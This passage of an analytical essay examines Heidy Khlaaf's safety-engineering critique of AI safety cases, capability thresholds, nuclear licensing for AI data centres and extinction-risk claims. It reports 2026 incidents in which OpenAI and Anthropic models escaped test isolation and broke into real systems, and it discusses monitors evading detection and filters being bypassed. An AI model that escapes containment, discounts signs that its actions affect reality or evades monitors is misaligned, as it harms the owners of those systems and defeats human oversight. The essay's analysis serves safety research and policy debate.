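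Anthropic's change is larger. Under earlier versions of its policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the "strong argument" in the table is part of the recommendations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep, and that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behave.

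Both companies now allow comparisons with other developers' models to count in release decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose the models already on the market create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and each new one adds 1 in 20,000. Every developer can call its own contribution small, but twenty releases would double the total risk. The NRC also defined its safety goals by comparison, as a fraction of the risk people face from other causes, but a reactor can't meet them just by being no more dangerous than other reactors. Khlaaf and Myers West had warned of a "race to the bottom", and Anthropic described the same pressure when it explained why it changed its policy.

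Anthropic also agrees with Khlaaf on who should make the final decision. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic and Khlaaf still disagree about what a company may do before such a body exists.

### The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets a developer rule out some dangers without estimating how likely they are. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, its developer doesn't need to know how many people want to make one. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need. Similarly, if a fault tree shows that cooling fails only when both pumps fail, and one pump cannot fail, the failure rate of the other is irrelevant.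 Khlaaf and her OpenAI colleagues had used the same reasoning to rate the weapons hazard for Codex.

Clymer and colleagues call this an "inability" argument. A red team lists the ways a model could help cause a catastrophe and designs harmless tasks that require the same skills. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it has hidden abilities. If the model still fails the tasks, the developer must argue that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers. This is difficult because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model.

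The argument weakens as models improve. A developer must then argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even without them. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very capable systems, and none received the top rating on all three. Anthropic (2026) faced this problem in practice by February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to judge how likely the safeguards are to fail, so the probability it had avoided estimating matters again.

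### The dispute over AI safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), its researchers have built on the work of Clymer's team to produce sketches and templates of safety cases, including an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyber attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the institute for relying on capability evaluations. In the institute's defence, a sketch can help researchers identify missing evidence, and it doesn't authorise anyone to operate a system.

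Their complaint about vocabulary is stronger here. The International AI Safety Report uses the proposal by Clymer's team as one of its sources for defining a safety case. Clymer and colleagues had warned that their definition, which covers only catastrophe, applied only to their own document. Readers who see the term elsewhere may not know that a safety case of this kind can leave out everyday errors.

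Safety engineers have also tried to adapt the traditional method. In The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases (2025), Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues offer a general structure for arguing that an AI system is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that this structure makes general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it contains no concrete risk thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

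The first objection is hard to reconcile with their own principle that a public body should set the threshold, since engineers who design a general method should then leave that number blank. The second would be serious if AI systems chose how many deaths to tolerate, but Clymer and colleagues, who also use the term "AI advisors", give them the narrower role of judging whether another AI system is safe. Human evaluators would treat that judgment as evidence, much as regulators treat expert testimony. Humans would still decide how many deaths to tolerate, although evaluators who could no longer check the advice would have little real control. Clymer and colleagues say that the AI systems of 2024 were far from credible enough for this role.

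They also propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, partly to counter the bias that the Nimrod review found. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineers already address this bias with "defeaters", which are stated reasons why an argument might be wrong. The two ideas are compatible, since outsiders with no stake in approval may think of more defeaters than insiders would.

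### Applying a threshold without a failure rate

Khlaaf and Myers West want thresholds as specific as a safety integrity level (SIL). But a threshold seems useless if nobody can tell whether a system meets it, and Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that estimating how often an AI model will cause harm was an open problem.

The two positions are consistent if the burden of proof lies with the developer, so that where a threshold applies, nobody may use a system until the developer has shown that it meets the threshold. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper states this rule, but both suggest it. Khlaaf and Myers West write that established engineering principles "would deem many AI systems unsafe and insecure for military use". A regulator can set a limit before knowing any failure rate, because the limit depends on what people will tolerate. If a chemical plant needs a shutdown system that meets SIL 3 and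 a supplier can't show that its system does, the plant has to buy a different one.

Taken literally, the rule would also exclude much ordinary software, because its failure rate is often impossible to measure. IEC 61508 accepts evidence about how the software was developed instead. Khlaaf therefore needs a reason to treat AI differently, and the 2024 paper provides one. A developer that can't trace its training data lacks much of that evidence. This is a better argument than the lack of a measured failure rate alone, though it would be weaker if developers kept better records of their training data.

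How much a developer can measure also depends on the task. An army could test a translation model on thousands of recorded calls and count the serious errors. The count would be less reliable in a new war with different dialects and deliberate deception, but it would provide a first estimate. Khlaaf and Myers West add that errors build up when one AI system feeds another. If translation, identification and the estimate of civilian casualties are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time.

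Catastrophic misuse is much harder to quantify. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 0.1 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could instead assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine them, much as Rasmussen's team did with pumps and valves. But a developer can't treat the filters' failures as independent, because an attacker will look for wording that defeats every filter at once. Such wording may work every time until the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its policy sets no upper limit for the result.

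Keeping an AI system out of use can also lead to deaths if the people doing the work make more mistakes. Suppose human analysts misidentify 1 target in 50 and an AI system misidentifies 1 in 200. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would exclude the AI system and leave the less accurate analysts in place. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. These differences are a good reason to distrust a simple comparison of average error rates, since one flaw in a widely used model can repeat the same mistake across a whole campaign, but they don't justify ignoring the comparison.

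Khlaaf and Myers West could also apply the burden of proof more broadly. If a legislature set a strict limit on catastrophic misuse, developers of the most capable models would struggle to show that they met it, and the rule would keep those models off the market. Khlaaf and Myers West exclude "speculative" capabilities from safety assessment because nobody can verify them. But when the developer has to prove safety, uncertainty about what a model can do counts against releasing it.

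## 2025–2026: nuclear licensing, AI incidents and the dispute over extinction risk

Khlaaf's comparison between AI and nuclear power assumes that nuclear regulators keep to their own standards. By late 2025 she thought AI companies were helping to weaken those standards. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, a fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, argued that governments were loosening nuclear rules to get electricity to AI data centres. They also objected to plans to have language models draft safety cases and other licensing documents.

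### The demand for power

AI companies were asking for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so faster licensing could not provide that power in time. The US government still adopted faster licensing as policy. In February 2025, an executive order gave the White House budget office oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and other independent agencies. An order in May required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, whether or not the design had a safety record, and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. Another order cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. The Department of Energy also started a pilot programme for reactors that need no NRC licence.

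Guerra and Khlaaf object that institutions with a stake in AI now influence how much radiation the public must tolerate, and that executive orders bypass democratic deliberation. But an elected president signed those orders, and Congress had already pushed the NRC towards faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Khlaaf's principle that democratic institutions should set risk thresholds therefore has to require more than approval by elected politicians, including something like the workshops, public comment and trial period that preceded the NRC's 1986 safety goals. Guerra and Khlaaf also overstate the NRC's past independence when they describe it as shielded from industry influence, since its core-melt target was the one the industry's association had requested.

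### Radiation with no safe dose

The May order called two principles of radiation protection unscientific. One, the linear no-threshold model (LNT), assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The other, ALARA, requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit.

The choice of model can greatly change a risk estimate. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses a rounded figure of 5 per cent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 millisieverts, or mSv). Under LNT, a dose of 10 mSv therefore adds a risk of 1 in 2,000, or 1,000 predicted deaths if an accident gave 2 million people that dose. A model that treated doses below 100 mSv as harmless would predict no deaths. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that dropping LNT would make reactors look safer in probabilistic risk assessments and so justify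 weaker designs.

ALARA depends on the same assumption. Under LNT, cutting the dose of 1,000 workers by 1 mSv each would prevent 0.05 expected deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisers suggested valuing each delayed cancer death at $1 million. At that value, the operator should spend up to $50,000 on the reduction, or nothing if such doses were harmless.

Critics of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model say the evidence of harm below about 100 mSv is weak or inconclusive. They point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, especially when a dose is spread over time, and some argue that the scientists who adopted the model in 1956 ignored contrary evidence. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that other studies put the risk of low doses higher than LNT does. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model.

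The evidence is inconclusive largely because the effect would be so small. If 1 person in 5 dies of cancer anyway, a study would need roughly 5 million exposed people and as many unexposed ones to detect the effect of 10 mSv. Regulators therefore have to extrapolate from higher doses. LNT is a cautious way to do this, and Guerra and Khlaaf are right that its critics have not established a better one.

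They are less careful with the dose limits, giving the public limit as 5 mSv in any one year. The usual international limit is 1 mSv a year. Older international rules allowed 5 mSv in a single year only in special circumstances, and only if the five-year average stayed at 1 mSv.

### The case for faster licensing

Critics of ALARA say that operators spend heavily on trivial dose reductions, which slows licensing and construction. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that ALARA already takes cost into account and does not demand the lowest possible dose. They cite a British government taskforce on the concern that operators are too cautious because they want to secure approval, and they would correct that practice while keeping ALARA. Their answer is reasonable, but they do not estimate how much delay the practice causes.

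Delay can also cause deaths. If a reactor opens five years late and a coal plant runs in the meantime, people nearby breathe the coal plant's pollution. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that nuclear power can help cut carbon emissions, but say the public loses this benefit when a reactor serves only a data centre. That depends on what would otherwise power the data centre. If the alternative is gas, the reactor still reduces emissions.

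Supporters of small modular reactors add that these reactors hold less radioactive material and can cool themselves through gravity and natural air circulation. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that companies will probably put several on one site, where a single event could disable them all, as the loss of power did at Fukushima. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's count of only four in operation and five under construction. A short review makes sense for the tenth copy of a proven reactor, because regulators have already studied the design and seen it run, but the 18-month deadline also applies to the first reactor of a new design.

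### Language models in licensing

Several companies have proposed using language models to write nuclear licensing documents faster. Lloyd's Register, for example, said a project with Microsoft would let engineers "draft new permitting documents more quickly". Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies misunderstand what licensing is for. Writing the documents forces the people responsible for a reactor to work out what could go wrong and how to control it. If a model writes them, the operator might submit a convincing argument that nobody at the plant has thought through.

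Expert review may not solve this, because people tend to trust computer output and subtle errors in fluent text are hard to spot. Guerra and Khlaaf cite NASA researchers who found no study of how well people supervise the automated writing of safety arguments. The researchers warned that the change "might set the human up to fail".

Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's other evidence is weaker. They compare leading models' scores of under 50 per cent on a 2024 test with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability they say nuclear systems need. But the test's designers had chosen questions that an earlier model got wrong, and the models had to answer without looking anything up. The reliability figure is also too low for important safety functions, since a shutdown system that works 95 per cent of the time would only meet SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. They also cite a study in which AI tools made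 experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but it tested tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

Their argument does not depend on those figures. If a model writes an application containing 2,000 factual statements and gets 1 in 200 wrong, and reviewers catch nine of the ten errors, one remains. It is unknown whether that is worse than a human-written application, and an operator who wants to use the model should have to make the comparison first. The answer will also vary by task. An engineer can easily check a passage that a model has found in an old application, but it is much harder to check that a list of hazards is complete.

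Guerra and Khlaaf are also concerned about keeping nuclear information secret. Microsoft said in its proposal that its system needs "real-time and project specific data", which could give AI companies access to sensitive nuclear information. Much of the knowledge behind power reactors is also useful for weapons, and attackers can sometimes extract a model's training data. An operator could reduce this danger by running the model on its own isolated computers, but that would not make the documents more accurate.

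### Falsifiability and the missing accident record

In September 2026, the public argument about AI turned to human extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces this shift to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

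Khlaaf rejected such warnings as unscientific. According to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, she told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". She asked in the Guardian for evidence and concrete examples, and in Nature she called the extinction threat "fear-mongering". She was much more worried about inaccurate AI systems in settings where mistakes kill people. In November she told WIRED that the field of risk assessment already had rigorous methods for judging AI's dangers.

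Those methods do expose a weakness in the warnings. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Everyone alive is exposed, but "AI" is too vague a description of the hazard. An engineer would want to know which system does what, and how people die as a result.

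Falsifiability is a less useful objection, because it applies to any estimate for a rare event. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate, since he thought survival was the more likely outcome. Similarly, a year without a core melt could not refute the estimate that Rasmussen's team made in 1975. But the team could defend its figure without an accident record, because they had calculated it from failure rates that other engineers could check.

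No published calculation of this kind supports Hubinger's figure. A forecaster could begin one by estimating how often an AI agent tries to get around its restrictions, how often it succeeds and how often monitors miss the attempt. Experiments can measure all three. Nobody has comparable data on whether people could then regain control, or on whether losing it would lead to extinction. Like filters against misuse, the safeguards might also fail together, in this case because the model is good at deceiving people. Rasmussen's team was overconfident despite having much better data, so the uncertainty range for an AI estimate should be very wide.

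Even a very rough estimate could matter. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, roughly 100 times the upper limit Starr proposed for the risk to an individual. If Hubinger's figure were 100 times too high, the risk would still be at about that limit.

Khlaaf herself accepts some estimates that nobody can test directly, since her defence of LNT relies on extrapolating from high doses of radiation to low ones. That extrapolation is much better supported than the extinction estimates because it starts from measured cancer rates. So her objection that the extinction estimates rest on little evidence is stronger than her objection that they cannot be tested directly.

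Waiting for better evidence could also be dangerous. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and expects the answers to come too late. His estimate needs support as much as Hubinger's does. But if only the catastrophe itself would settle the question, a regulator has to act on weaker evidence.

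### Containment and alignment in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this; the models did it while trying to solve the test.

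Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the models reached Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's report partly supports her. The company had warnings, because its agents had already used the same internal software in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. The report also concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products would have detected the intrusion, and that security controls should work independently of one another, as in nuclear defence in depth. However, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, so keeping the software up to date would not have been enough.

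Anthropic examined similar incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it assessed, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

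Khlaaf's explanation and Anthropic's are compatible. In a fault tree, the break-in requires both a model that attacks a real system and a barrier that fails to stop it, so either better security or better model behaviour would have prevented the harm. Khlaaf is right that a company should not need a perfectly aligned model to keep a test under control.

Security engineering has limits, however. A barrier that stops one model may contain a flaw that a more capable model can find. Many useful agents also need access to real systems. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments must be able to change them, so isolation cannot stop it from cancelling the wrong ones. The hospital can limit what the agent may do and keep a way to reverse its actions, but how the agent behaves within those limits still matters.

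### Mathematical proofs and reliability

In their 2025 paper on thresholds, Khlaaf and Myers West also claimed that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because AI systems have since solved open problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major problem in optimisation. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, according to Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*.

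The agents may have recombined techniques that people had already developed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But human mathematicians also build on earlier techniques. If every new result counts as within the training data, no result could disprove the claim, and it would fail the test that Khlaaf applies to warnings of extinction.

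The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If 10,000 agents try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a proof checker can reject the failures. A model that advised reactor operators with the same success rate would be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the operators might have only one chance to act.

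AI with better mathematical ability could still help safety engineers by making proofs easier to produce in formal verification, Khlaaf's own field. Engineers could trust a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it. They would still need to make sure the software's specification was right, because even a correct proof won't reveal a hazard that the specification omits.

### Self-regulation, audits and capability limits

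In a September 2026 essay for Nature, *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as companies in aviation and banking do. Her colleague Boyan Milanov went further in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that the industry's calls for regulation are attempts to set its own standards.

The companies have financial reasons to shape the rules, but this does not make their warnings false or insincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is sceptical of the warnings but thinks the people making them are sincere. He adds that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. Some of the rules the companies request would also bind them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety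 rules based on what models can do. A law can constrain a company that asked for it if someone else writes the requirements.

Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Under the supervision of a government agency, that organisation oversees American brokerages and can fine them. A similar body for AI could satisfy Khlaaf's demand for penalties, but its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and who could overrule them.

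Two more recent measures can be compared with the criteria in Khlaaf's earlier work, although the comparison is not hers. She wants a public body to set the tolerable level of risk, and evidence about each intended use of a system before anyone relies on it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). This partly addresses Khlaaf's complaint about self-regulation. But an annual audit may come after a model's release, and if auditors check against the developer's own safety framework, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Auditors will also need better methods and access because, as Brundage and his co-authors (2026) point out, outsiders currently lack reliable ways to verify developers' safety claims.

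OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would apply earlier. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). By early December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined OpenAI in calling for strict limits, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

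The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Khlaaf's position requires. But it limits a model's capability, while risk also depends on use: the same model can be harmless in a word game and dangerous in a weapons system. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, which does not indicate where people will use it. A capability limit could still be a useful proxy for risk, like the NRC's core-melt target. However, that target supported a public goal for how much risk people should bear, whereas OpenAI's proposal has no such goal and would have developers agree on the limits among themselves.
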